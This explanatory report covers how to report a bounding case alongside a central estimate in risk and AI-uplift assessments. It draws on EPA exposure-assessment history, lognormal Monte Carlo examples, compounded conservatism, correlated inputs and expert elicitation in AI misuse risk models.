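# Reporting a Bounding Case Beside the Central Estimate in Risk and Uplift Assessments

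## What do "central estimate" and "bounding case" mean?

A risk assessment sets out how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. Assessors usually have to put a number on something they cannot measure directly, and they can report two different figures. The central estimate is their single best guess. The bounding case is a deliberately high but plausible figure for how large the risk could be. Environmental regulators in the United States have worked with both for decades, and emergency planners in the United Kingdom base their plans on a high figure. Researchers who measure how much AI systems help people with dangerous tasks now face the same choice, as do companies that publish risk reports on their own models.

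Fish consumption is a good first example because both figures come from real diets. An official assessing a contaminant in a river has to know how much fish people eat. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) reports that adults from four Native American nations on the Columbia River eat 59 grams of fish a day on average and 170 grams a day at the 95th percentile, the level that only one adult in twenty exceeds. The official would use the average to predict how much contaminant the whole community takes in, and the 95th percentile to set a limit that also protects people who eat a lot of fish. Reporting only the average would leave out the heavy eaters, and reporting only the high figure would lead readers to think that a typical adult eats almost three times as much fish as they actually do.

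### Median, mean and percentile

Both figures are points on a distribution, which is the full set of values a quantity takes together with how often, or how probably, it takes each of them. Suppose that ten cyberattacks cost their victims the following sums, in thousands of dollars (the numbers are invented):

1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 24, 140

The median is the middle value, with half the cases below it and half above. Here it falls between the fifth and sixth attacks, at 5. The mean is the total divided by the number of cases, so here it is 200 divided by 10, or 20. Eight of the ten victims lost less than the mean, because one attack that cost 140 raises it. If that attack had cost 1,140, the mean would be 120 but the median would still be 5. This distribution is skewed, meaning it has a long tail on one side. Distributions of losses, doses and death tolls are often skewed too.

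A percentile is the value below which a stated share of the distribution lies. The 80th percentile of the ten losses is somewhere between 10 and 24, so the mean is a fairly high percentile. The list is too short to show the 95th percentile, because each attack makes up a tenth of it. An analyst who quotes one from ten cases has assumed a shape for the tail and calculated from that.

"Central estimate" is therefore ambiguous until a report specifies whether it means the mean or the median. EPA's 2019 handbook places central exposure near the median, but its online guide, *Exposure Assessment Tools by Approaches*, accepts either and recommends giving both when they differ substantially. For example, a 2003 survey by Sechena and colleagues, cited by EPA, found that Asian-American and Pacific Islander residents of King County, Washington, had a mean seafood intake of 117.2 grams a day and a median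 of 89.

When a central estimate comes from expert judgement, it may also be the mode, the single most likely value. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the inputs to a model of AI-assisted attacks. They cite earlier research in which experts tended to report the mode when asked for a central value. For open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, they fit a curve whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the mode and a and b are the lowest and highest values the curve allows. With a = 10, m = 20 and b = 150, the mean is 40, double the expert's best guess, because the range extends much further above the mode than below it.

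### Variability and uncertainty

A high percentile can describe either variability or uncertainty, which are easy to confuse. Variability means real differences between people, attackers or events. EPA gives the example of how much water people drink, which would still differ from person to person even if the assessor knew everything about it. With more data, an assessor can describe variability better but cannot reduce it. Uncertainty means lack of knowledge about a quantity, and more data can reduce it.

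Take some invented hackers. The average one, working with an AI system, causes $20,000 of damage a year, and one in twenty causes more than $100,000. The 95th-percentile attacker is then a $100,000 attacker. Now suppose that investigators have seen only a few dozen cases. Their best guess for the average is about right, but they still allow a 5% chance that it is above $35,000. This $35,000 is the 95th percentile of their belief about the average attacker. A thousand more cases would bring it down towards $20,000, while the 95th-percentile attacker would stay near $100,000, because the hackers really do differ. A careless report could print either figure as "the 95th percentile", though one is nearly three times the other. (A very cautious analyst might add a pessimistic estimate of what the 95th-percentile attacker does, which allows for both variability and uncertainty and comes out higher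 again.)

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion to the cyber paper, are more explicit about this than most. For each input, they ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They state that these ranges represent "epistemic" uncertainty, the expert's lack of knowledge, and leave out "aleatory" variance, the natural variation in the quantity itself. Elsewhere, though, they describe their simulation as a way to capture the natural variation of outcomes, which seems to conflict with that statement. The cyber paper describes the final output more clearly, as a distribution of the experts' beliefs about expected annual damage. The 95th percentile of that distribution is a pessimistic estimate of the damage in an average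 year, and the damage in a bad year could be much higher.

Readers usually see uncertainty reported as an interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would produce intervals containing the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A 95% credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart, a range that the analyst believes has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and some starting assumptions. The upper end of either can serve as a bounding case, but it is slightly higher than the 95th percentile. A 95% interval normally leaves out 2.5% on each side, so the top of a credible interval is the 97.5th percentile of the analyst's probability distribution.

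Intervals from experts need more care because the experts choose their own confidence levels. An expert who reports 80% confidence in a range leaves a 20% chance that the true value lies outside it. If that 20% is split evenly between the two ends, the "highest plausible value" is only the expert's 90th percentile.

### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

AI assessments often estimate uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. Other researchers report the difference between the two in percentage points. If 5% of people complete a task unaided and 10% complete it with AI, the uplift is 2× by the first definition and 5 percentage points by the second. Both are correct, but a 2× uplift from a different unaided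 rate would be a different number of percentage points.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2× | 5 percentage points |
| 50% | 55% | 1.1× | 5 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2× | 0.1 percentage points |

The ratio is useful because it has no units. A value of 1 means no change whatever the task, so Vaccaro and colleagues can compare changes in quiz scores with changes in the number of items someone processes per minute. But a ratio doesn't show how many more successes there are. In a thousand attempts, the doubling in the first row yields 50 additional successes, while the doubling in the last row yields one.

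Ratios also can't be calculated when nobody succeeds unaided, because that would mean dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite in this case and take it as a warning that AI has made a previously incapable person capable. That makes sense if the true unaided rate is zero, but it is a risky inference in a small trial. If none of 20 unaided participants succeeds, the data are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14% (at that rate, all 20 would fail about one time in twenty). A single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite, even though the result is unremarkable.

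The word "uplift" is also used in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, reports that some organisations mean any gain in human performance, others mean help to malicious actors, and OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one model version to the next. The paper prefers "treatment effect", the difference between the outcome with AI and the outcome without, because that can be negative, while "uplift" presumes a gain. Assessments also need to define success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition should follow from an explicit model of the risk. Success could be recorded as a yes or no after a fixed time, although the paper favours several measurements along the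 way.

A trial's headline result is an average over its participants, so it can hide variability among them. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of success unaided and AI raises everyone's chance to 10%, the central estimate is an average uplift of 5 percentage points. The estimate is the same if AI does nothing for 90 of them and raises the other ten to 55%, even though those ten have each gained 50 points. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out, an average near zero can hide large effects in subgroups, and for misuse the subgroup may be what matters.

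### From high percentile to theoretical worst case

Assessors have many names for high estimates. EPA has assigned numbers to several of them, but the numbers do not quite follow the order the names seem to imply in ordinary English, which is, from lowest to highest: high percentile, reasonable maximum, reasonable worst case, and theoretical worst case.

| Name | Where the figure lies |
|---|---|
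| High percentile | At a stated point, such as the 95th; EPA counts anything above the 90th as high-end |
| Reasonable maximum exposure | Roughly the 90th to the 99.9th percentile |
| Reasonable worst case (EPA) | Between the 90th and 98th percentiles |
| Reasonable worst case (UK government) | A severe but plausible scenario, chosen by judgement, with no fixed percentile |
| Theoretical worst case | Usually somewhat above the most exposed real person |
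| Bounding estimate (EPA) | Above every real exposure |

Reasonable maximum exposure is the highest exposure that EPA reasonably expects at a contaminated site under Superfund, the US clean-up programme. According to the ranges in EPA's online guide, it can be well above a "reasonable worst case", even though that name sounds more alarming. The start of the "maximum" range also differs between documents. It is the 98th percentile in the online guide, which follows EPA guidelines from 1992, and the 99th in the 2019 handbook. Readers therefore learn little from one of these names unless the report also gives a percentile or describes the scenario.

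More importantly, the figures in the first four rows are meant to describe a person who exists or an event that could well happen. For a theoretical worst case, the assessor instead assumes that everything that could plausibly increase the exposure does so at once, which happens to nobody in most populations.

A bounding estimate goes further, and EPA uses it only to decide whether a source of exposure can be dropped from an assessment. Assessors set it above any real exposure, typically by choosing high values for all the main inputs together. If even this figure is below the level of concern, they can drop the source. Otherwise, they have learned only that they need better data, since the true figure may be far lower. In this report, "bounding case" has a looser meaning. It is a high figure that could still turn out to be true, and it belongs in the first four rows of the table.

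### Safety margins

A bounding case is an estimate, but it is also easy to confuse with a safety margin, which is a change to the rule for acting on estimates. Vaccaro and colleagues use fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Suppose a company adopts this as its trigger for stronger safeguards, and its analysts report a central estimate of 2× and a bounding case of 4×. Neither reaches the trigger. The company may still prefer to act too early rather than too late, and so add a safety margin by lowering the trigger from 5× to 3×. The estimates are unchanged, but the bounding case now exceeds the trigger, while the central estimate remains below it.

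The analysts could have got the same result by raising their high figure from 4× to 6× "to be safe". Readers would then be unable to tell how much of the figure reflected what the analysts believe about the model and how much was added caution. If the company also lowered its trigger, it would count the same caution twice.

How wide the margin should be depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues think a missed danger is the worse error in this field. That seems right for catastrophic misuse, but it is a judgement about consequences that no uplift trial can settle. EPA also separates analysis from judgement. The assessor analyses how much each factor matters to the result, and the decision-maker weighs the factors against one another, with input from the people affected. Someone who disagrees with the company about how bad each error is can then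 argue for a trigger of two or four without disputing the measurements.

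## How did environmental regulators come to report both figures?

Until the early 1990s, EPA's assessors often summed up the risk from a chemical in one number, which could be the risk to a hypothetical person called the "maximum exposed individual". An assessor might estimate the cancer risk for a homeowner who spends his whole life at the edge of a contaminated site. This figure was convenient for a cautious regulator because if that homeowner was safe, so was everyone else.

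However, assessors did not agree on how extreme this person should be. EPA's *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992) criticised the agency's own vocabulary. Assessors had applied "maximum exposed individual", "worst case" and "reasonable worst case" to various ad hoc estimates. Some assessors meant the most exposed person in the actual population, while others meant the highest exposure anyone could possibly have. Even the actual person's exposure is very hard to estimate, because uncertainty grows towards the extreme end of a distribution. An assessor using a computer simulation may not be able to tell whether its highest values are within the real range or above it.

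### The reasonable maximum exposure

Before 1989, EPA's Superfund programme estimated exposure for two cases, an average and an upper bound. Its guidance that year replaced them with a single case, the reasonable maximum exposure, which is well above the average but still possible. EPA wanted to base clean-up decisions on this case. The agency accepted that two figures gave readers some idea of the uncertainty, but it objected that the upper bound might exceed any possible exposure and that the average was lower than what much of the population might experience.

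To calculate it, an assessor uses this equation:

intake = (C × CR × EF × ED) / (BW × AT)

C is the concentration of the chemical in the water, soil or food. CR is the contact rate, such as the litres of water a person drinks in a day. EF is the number of days of exposure a year, ED is the number of years, BW is body weight and AT is the averaging time in days. The result is the amount of chemical a person takes in per kilogram of body weight per day.

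EPA gave assessors a rule for each input:

- For concentration, they start from the average, because few people are in contact with the most contaminated spot for decades. A few samples give only a rough average, so they use its 95% upper confidence limit. If that limit is above the highest concentration anyone has measured, they use the highest measurement.
- For contact rate, they use the 95th percentile, or the 90th if they don't have the 95th.
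- For frequency and duration, they also use the 95th percentile if they can, but the data rarely exist. They can assume that a resident stays for 30 years, which was the 90th percentile in national statistics on how long people live in one home.
- For body weight, they use the average, which is 70 kg for people drinking the water over a lifetime.
- Averaging time depends on the type of harm. For cancer, they spread the total dose over a 70-year lifetime. For other long-term effects, they average over the period of exposure.

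EPA deliberately mixed high and average values because it wanted the combination to be a reasonable maximum, and setting every input high would usually give an exposure that nobody has. For example, a light person gets a larger dose per kilogram from the same amount of water, so the most cautious choice would combine a 95th-percentile intake with a 5th-percentile weight. EPA rejected this because the smallest person is unlikely to drink the most. It also rejected combining a very high intake with a very high weight, since a smaller person could then have a higher dose per kilogram and the result would not be a maximum.

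The upper confidence limit on concentration allows for uncertainty, while the 95th percentile for drinking water describes variability. Because the final figure combines the two, it has no exact percentile, and two equally contaminated sites can have different reasonable maximum exposures just because assessors took more samples at one of them. EPA acknowledged that assessors would need professional judgement as well as numbers to decide what was "reasonable".

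Suppose a cancer-causing chemical has leaked into a town's wells. In the table below, the 30-year stay, the body weight and the 70-year lifetime come from EPA's guidance, and the other values are illustrative.

| Input | Average case | Reasonable maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration (micrograms per litre) | 5 | 8 |
| Water drunk (litres per day) | 1.4 | 2 |
| Days per year | 365 | 365 |
| Years at the address | 9 | 30 |
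| Body weight (kg) | 70 | 70 |
| Averaging time (days) | 25,550 | 25,550 |
| Intake (micrograms per kg per day) | 0.013 | 0.098 |

For the reasonable maximum, the equation gives 175,200 (8 × 2 × 365 × 30) divided by 1,788,500 (70 × 25,550), or 0.098. For the average case, it gives 22,995 divided by the same number, or 0.013. The reasonable maximum is more than seven times the average, mostly because the longer stay multiplies the intake by 3.3. The higher concentration multiplies it by 1.6, and the extra water by 1.4.

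Assessors still calculated the figure in different ways. In a supplement to *Risk assessment guidance for Superfund*, EPA published standard default values, acknowledged that people had interpreted the concentration rule in various ways, and promised separate guidance on it.

### The 1992 memorandum

Henry Habicht, EPA's deputy administrator, made fuller reporting agency-wide policy in February 1992. In *EPA Memorandum from Henry Habicht*, he complained that assessments lost important information as they moved up the agency, and that the results had often "been boiled down to a point estimate of risk" by the time they reached the decision-maker and the public. He added that industry, environmental groups and the agency's own contractors used the same shorthand.

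One of Habicht's examples was a risk of one in a million. If that is the average risk near a factory, many people there face a higher one, but if it is the risk to the most exposed person, everyone else's is lower. Habicht reported that many people compared such figures as if they were equivalent. He also wanted common measurements because EPA's Science Advisory Board had urged the agency to concentrate on the largest possible reductions in risk. Officials can't rank problems fairly if one office reports average risks and another reports maximum ones.

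The policy applied immediately to new reports, presentations and decision packages from every office. In the guidance attached to the memorandum, EPA asked for three kinds of "descriptor", its word for a way of stating a risk:

- the risk to individuals, including both the central tendency and the high end
- the risk to important subgroups, such as toddlers who play in contaminated soil or people who are unusually sensitive to the chemical
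- the risk to the population as a whole, such as the expected number of cases or the number of people above some level of risk

Assessors could leave one out only if it clearly did not apply. EPA wanted several because decision-makers ask several questions, and the answer to one can be badly wrong for another. In the town with the contaminated wells, an official could estimate the number of cancer cases by multiplying the average risk by the number of residents, provided that risk rises in proportion to dose. Using the reasonable maximum instead would give more than seven times as many cases. The number of cases can also mislead, as in EPA's later example of 100 people who each have a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of cancer. The expected number of cases is 0.01, which seems negligible, so the individual risk is usually more useful for a group that small.

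EPA accepted either the mean or the median as the measure of central tendency, as long as the assessor labelled it. The label matters because the mean can be well above the median. According to EPA's May 1992 guidelines, it is not unusual for the mean exposure to be at the 75th percentile or higher.

The high end runs from about the 90th percentile to the most exposed person in the population. EPA told assessors not to use the term for worst-case scenarios or bounding estimates. Assessors with good data could report the 90th, 95th or 98th percentile directly, or simulate the distribution. With less data, they could set one or a few of the most influential inputs at or near their maximum and leave the rest at their means. With almost no data, they could start from a bounding estimate and lower the inputs until the combination seemed realistic, although EPA warned that the result would be very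 uncertain.

Simulations that pick each input separately can overestimate the highest exposures. They will occasionally combine extremely strong paint fumes with a very long day of painting, but EPA pointed out that someone breathing fumes that strong may well stop early. The agency advised caution about using simulated values above the 99.9th percentile as high-end estimates. For a population of only 100 people, it suggested treating values above the 99.5th or 99.9th percentile as bounding estimates.

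EPA also allowed answers to "what if" questions, such as what happens if someone applies a pesticide without protective equipment. Such an answer gives the risk under those conditions but not how many people, if any, work that way.

### Why a bounding estimate can rule a risk out but not in

The town's wells also show why EPA kept bounding estimates separate. If the highest concentration in any sample is 20 micrograms per litre, a 50 kg resident who drinks four litres a day at that concentration for 70 years has an intake of 20 × 4 / 50, or 1.6 micrograms per kilogram per day. This is 16 times the reasonable maximum, and we can assume nobody in the town has an intake that high.

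If the level of concern is 2, the assessor can drop drinking water from the assessment without more sampling, because everyone in the town takes in less than 1.6.

Now suppose the level of concern is 0.5. The bounding estimate of 1.6 is more than three times as high, but it shows only that real intakes are below 1.6, and they could be on either side of 0.5. The reasonable maximum is 0.098, about a fifth of the level of concern, so the water is probably not a problem. An assessor who presented the 1.6 as a finding would have alarmed the town for no good reason. EPA therefore told assessors never to use a bounding estimate as an estimate of actual exposure.

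### Revisions since 1992

EPA made few changes to the policy in 1995, and its *Guidance for Risk Characterization* (1995) described the new version as a set of clarifications. The most useful one required assessors to distinguish variability from uncertainty. EPA considered it generally inappropriate to merge the two into one distribution, because decision-makers can't easily interpret the result. The agency also noted that the high end of a large population contains many people. In a city of a million, 100,000 residents are above the 90th percentile. A single high-end figure hides big differences among them, so the assessor should report the range.

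To get offices to follow the guidance, the agency also issued its *Policy for Risk Characterization at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1995) that March and gave them until 30 May to submit draft plans. Superfund assessors could also report both figures again, because the standard reporting tables from EPA (2001) allow one version for the reasonable maximum exposure and another for the central tendency.

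EPA updated its exposure guidelines in October 2019. The percentiles hardly changed, apart from the small shift in where the "maximum" range begins. The new guidelines still treat variability and uncertainty separately, and they set out a tiered approach in which assessors can begin with a simple screening analysis and refine it later. The larger changes include a separate chapter on vulnerable groups, such as children and tribal communities, and another on planning how to communicate the results.

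### What carries over to AI misuse

The reporting rules apply well to uplift assessments. A 2× uplift for the average participant in a trial is a different finding from a 2× uplift for the most capable participants, just as EPA's two one-in-a-million risks were different, so a report has to specify which group its figure describes. Bounding estimates work here too. Suppose a developer assumes that every user who asks about a certain weapon has a laboratory and the necessary training, and follows the model's advice perfectly. If the expected harm is still below the level of concern, the developer can drop that route from the assessment. If it is above, the developer needs a more realistic estimate before claiming that the model is dangerous.

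Under its Superfund rule on unlikely events, EPA let assessors drop a very improbable source of exposure unless the consequences would be catastrophic. Much of the misuse that AI developers worry about would fall under that exception.

The percentiles are harder to apply to AI misuse. EPA can survey thousands of people about how much fish they eat, so the 95th percentile describes someone a researcher could find. Nobody can take a random sample of AI-assisted attackers, because serious attacks are rare and the people behind them hide. A 95th percentile in a misuse model therefore usually reflects expert judgment, as in the cyber model by Murray and colleagues, with no measured distribution to check it against.

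Attackers also adapt, which weakens the case for mixing high and average inputs. EPA could leave body weight at its average because the smallest person rarely drinks the most water. But a skilled group of hackers will look for the most capable model and the most vulnerable target, and will keep trying until something works. High values for several inputs may occur together because the attackers chose them, so an estimate that leaves some inputs at their averages could underestimate the risk. The data also go out of date faster, because a new model can change what attackers can do within months, while the length of time people stay in their homes changes slowly.

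EPA's "what if" descriptor may fit many AI risks better than its high-end one. A developer could estimate the damage that a competent group would do with six months of unrestricted access to a model, and publish the estimate with those assumptions. It would not need to know how likely the scenario is, but it could not call the result a 95th percentile.

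## How is a bounding case calculated from a risk model?

Nobody can look up how much damage AI-assisted criminals will do next year, so analysts split it into parts that are easier to estimate. The simplest misuse model has three:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how much a new AI system will add to the annual cost of extortion attacks on dental clinics. Her best guesses are 100 extra attempts a year, a 1% chance that each attempt succeeds, and $100,000 of damage per success. Multiplying them gives a central estimate of $100,000 a year.

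An analyst can calculate a bounding case by describing each input with a distribution, simulating the model many times, and taking a high percentile of the results. This is better than replacing the three best guesses with high ones and multiplying again, which usually gives a much higher result than the analyst intended.

### From distributions to a percentile

The analyst first chooses a distribution for each input to represent her uncertainty about it. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It suits quantities that can't be negative and that she could easily have wrong by a multiple, because it makes a value below a fifth of the median as likely as one above five times the median. The standard deviation of the logarithm, or "log standard deviation", sets the width. If it is 1, the 95th percentile is e^1.645 times the median, or about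 5.2 times, because a bell curve reaches its 95th percentile at 1.645 standard deviations above the middle.

| Input | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts per year | 100 | 518 |
| Probability of success | 1% | 5.2% |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $518,000 |

Next, a computer draws one value at random from each distribution and multiplies the three. One run might have 240 attempts, a 0.6% chance of success and $310,000 of damage per success, which comes to about $446,000. The computer does this 100,000 times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation.

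Finally, the analyst sorts the results from lowest to highest. The middle one is the median, about $100,000. The 95,000th is the 95th percentile, about $1.7 million, which is her bounding case. The mean is about $450,000, so she could also defend a central estimate 4.5 times as high as her first one.

The shape of the distributions matters most in the tail. A lognormal is a poor choice for a probability of 40%, because some draws would exceed 100%. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues use beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, for probabilities. For counts and dollar amounts, they use a related distribution with a fixed minimum and maximum. The cap prevents absurd results, but it also stops any simulated attack from costing more than the maximum fitted to an expert's range. They acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, in which rare catastrophes account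 for much of the expected harm, and that experts struggle to estimate such tails by intuition. They suggest modelling the tail separately.

### Compounded conservatism

If the analyst skips the simulation and multiplies the three 95th percentiles, she gets $13.9 million, which is 139 times the median and eight times the true 95th percentile. This overshoot, called compounded conservatism, puts her figure near the 99.8th percentile.

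It happens because a nasty surprise in one input usually comes with ordinary values in the others. One run in twenty has more than 518 attempts. Only one in twenty of those also has a success rate above 5.2%, and only one in twenty of those has damage above $518,000, so all three happen together in one run in 8,000. (Other combinations can also exceed $13.9 million, such as extreme damage with moderately high values elsewhere, which is why the total is one in 460.)

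The overshoot is easy to calculate with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On the log scale, the product of the three 95th percentiles is 3 × 1.645, or 4.935, above the median. But independent errors partly cancel, so the log standard deviation of the product is only √3, or about 1.73. The simple product is therefore 4.935 / 1.73, or 2.85, standard deviations above the median, whereas the true 95th percentile is 1.645 above it. That true 95th percentile is e^(1.645 × 1.73), or about 17 times the median, and the mean is e^(3/2), or about 4.5 times the median.

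For k independent lognormal inputs of equal width, the product of the 95th percentiles lies z standard deviations above the median, where

z = 1.645 × k / √k = 1.645√k

| Number of inputs | Product of the 95th percentiles (× median) | True 95th percentile (× median) | Where the product lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 95th percentile |
| 2 | 27 | 10 | 99th percentile |
| 3 | 139 | 17 | 99.8th percentile |
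| 6 | about 19,000 | 56 | 99.997th percentile |

The overshoot is smaller when one input is much more uncertain than the others. For unequal widths, k/√k becomes the sum of the log standard deviations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. With log standard deviations of 2, 0.3 and 0.3, the simple product is only at about the 98th percentile, because the wide input accounts for nearly all the uncertainty.

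An analyst without simulation software could set all three inputs at their 83rd percentiles, which gives the correct 95th percentile for the product. EPA's practice of mixing high and average inputs also works fairly well here. Setting one input at its 95th percentile and the other two at their means gives 14 times the median, while the true 95th percentile is 17 times the median.

Multiplying 95th percentiles also gives too high a figure in a published AI risk model. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the deaths that individuals or very small groups might cause by starting an epidemic. In one scenario, AI systems help many more science graduates with laboratory work and planning. The 95th percentile is then 12.75% for the yearly probability of an epidemic and 10 million for deaths in such an epidemic. Their product is 1,275,000 expected deaths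 a year, about four times the 95th percentile of 305,000 in Righetti's simulation. In the baseline scenario, without the extra help from AI, the product is also four times too high, at 140,000 against 35,000.

### Inputs that move together

All of this assumes independence. If the three inputs are perfectly correlated, a run with the 95th-percentile number of attempts also has the 95th-percentile success rate and the 95th-percentile damage. No errors cancel, so the simple product of 139 times the median is exactly the 95th percentile. Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If every pair of logarithms has a correlation of ρ, the log variance of the three-input product is 3 + 6ρ, which gives these results:

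| Correlation (ρ) | Mean (× median) | 95th percentile (× median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 56 |
| 1 | 90 | 139 |

An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will set the bounding case too low. This assumption changes the mean even more than the 95th percentile, so her central estimate could be badly wrong too.

Because these distributions describe the analyst's uncertainty, the inputs are positively correlated if an error in one makes a similar error in the others more likely, as is often the case for AI misuse. If the analyst has underestimated how good a model is at hacking, she has probably also underestimated how many people will try it and how often they will succeed. Errors can also be in opposite directions. Large companies lose more in a successful attack but usually have better defences, so if attackers turn out to prefer them, harm per success will be higher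 than she thought and the success rate will be lower.

Murray and colleagues deal with part of this by tying each input to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Their experts estimate the number of attackers, the success rate and other inputs for an AI system that can complete a particular task, so all the inputs rise together when the system improves. They also ask for the probability of each step in an attack given that the previous step succeeded. Suppose half of all attackers get into a network and half of all attackers could take control of it once inside. Multiplying these gives 25%, but if the ones who get in are mostly the skilled ones, 90% of them may go on to take control, which would make the true figure 45%.

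They handle disagreement between experts in a similar way, by drawing all the inputs for a run from one expert. If a cautious expert puts each of three inputs at 10 and a relaxed one puts each at 1, the product is 1,000 in half the runs and 1 in the other half, with a mean of about 500. If the computer instead picked an expert separately for each input, the product would reach 1,000 in only one run in eight, and the mean would fall to about 166. Mixing the experts produces moderate sets of inputs that neither expert gave, so very high results become rarer.

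However, once the expert and the AI system are fixed, the simulation draws each input separately. If an expert has underestimated attackers in general, all of that expert's inputs will be too low, and the simulation won't reflect this shared error.

Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that breaking a risk into parts can make it easier to estimate, but that a model with more parameters is more likely to have correlated ones, which amplify its errors. Extra parameters also give researchers more choices that outsiders find hard to check. Halstead and Righetti's own model has three parameters for each of five classes of attacker: capability, willingness, and the damage they would do.

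A model's structure can be wrong, as well as its inputs. An analyst who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in an attack assumes that every step is essential, but attackers often have alternatives. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who can get in through either a phishing email or a software flaw. If the two routes have probabilities p and q and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). With 30% for each, it is 51%. An analyst who models only the phishing email will get 30%, and using a high percentile of that estimate doesn't account for the software flaw.

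To check for such errors, Halstead and Righetti also asked their respondents to estimate the overall risk without using the model. A large gap between the two answers would suggest that the respondents disagree with how the model is built.

### When the 95th percentile is zero

Percentiles stop being useful when the harm comes from a rare catastrophe. If an attack that kills 10,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year, and there are no deaths otherwise, the mean is 100 deaths a year, but the median and the 95th percentile are both zero. A bounding case set at the 95th percentile would then be lower than a central estimate set at the mean, and a reader who saw only the percentiles would conclude that there was no risk.

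A higher percentile doesn't solve the problem. The 99.5th is 10,000 deaths, so the analyst can choose between a bounding case of zero and one equal to the whole catastrophe. The bounding case also depends on the length of the period. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is 9.6%, so the 95th percentile of the death toll is 10,000, even though the yearly risk is the same.

The analyst can solve this by bounding the probability or the expected harm instead of the outcome in a particular year. Suppose her median for the yearly probability of an attack is 1% and her 95th percentile is 4%. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, expected deaths are 100 a year at the median and 400 at the 95th percentile. These figures change smoothly as the evidence changes, and they can be compared with those for other risks. But no year would have 400 deaths, so she should also report the probability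 and size of the event, as in "a 1% chance a year, possibly as high as 4%, of an attack that kills about 10,000 people."

Righetti's report on bioterrorism puts bounds on the probability of an epidemic and on expected deaths, rather than on actual deaths in a year. The baseline probability of an epidemic is 0.15% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%, so both the median and the 95th percentile of actual deaths in a year would be zero.

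Analysts can also give the probability that harm exceeds some fixed amount. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents for the probability that at least one worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers, would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. The median answer roughly tripled when they told respondents to assume that AI could help a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the rare and powerful exploits such worms need. Murray and colleagues report expected damage but accept that decision-makers may prefer this kind of probability.

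### Getting ranges from experts

Good data on these inputs rarely exist, so analysts ask experts. Few experts can draw a whole distribution, but most can give a few quantiles (values at chosen percentiles). The analyst then fits a curve to them. Suppose an expert's best guess for the number of attempts is 100, and she is 80% sure that the true number is between 20 and 500. If the remaining 20% is split evenly above and below that range, 500 is her 90th percentile. A lognormal curve through these points has a 95th percentile of about 790, well above her "highest plausible" figure of 500.

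Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made their estimates alone, discussed them in an online workshop, and then revised them alone. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, led the workshop. The work was slow. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, each expert had to give a best guess and a range for ten inputs at each of five levels of AI capability, or 50 guesses and 50 ranges in total.

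Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow. When psychologists have asked people for ranges they are 90% sure of, the true value has usually fallen outside the range much more than 10% of the time. People tend to start from their best guess and move too little in each direction, and they leave out possibilities they haven't thought of. A wide range can also make an expert look ignorant. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but experts on catastrophic misuse get almost no such feedback. Murray and colleagues let experts choose their own confidence levels partly because earlier research suggested that this reduces such errors.

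Ranges that are too narrow can make a bounding case much too low. Suppose that the 90% ranges in the dental clinic example contain the truth only 70% of the time. The correct log standard deviation for each range is then about 1.6 instead of 1, and the true 95th percentile rises from 17 times the median to about 92 times. The simple product of 139, which looked absurd before, would be only about 50% above the correct value. That would be luck, so an analyst who suspects overconfidence should widen the ranges openly and then simulate.

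It is hard to tell which experts are overconfident when nobody knows the truth. Murray and colleagues checked whether their experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average, as someone who took disagreement seriously might do. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38 across the experts. The experts treated uncertainty very differently, but the whole group could still be wrong.

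### Pooling several experts

Analysts must then combine the experts' answers, and the method they use can change the bounding case severalfold. For example, nine experts might each give a lognormal distribution for the damage from an attack. Eight of the distributions have a median of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $20 million. The ninth has a median of $100 million and a 95th percentile of $200 million.

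| Pooling method | Pooled 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| Median of the nine 95th percentiles | 20 |
| Mean of the nine 95th percentiles | 40 |
| 95th percentile of the mixture | 105 |

To make the mixture, the computer picks an expert at random for each run and draws from that expert's distribution. About 11% of the runs come from the ninth expert, and these include nearly all the highest results. The mixture's median is about 11, so the central estimate barely changes. Its mean is about 22, higher than the 95th percentile for eight of the nine experts.

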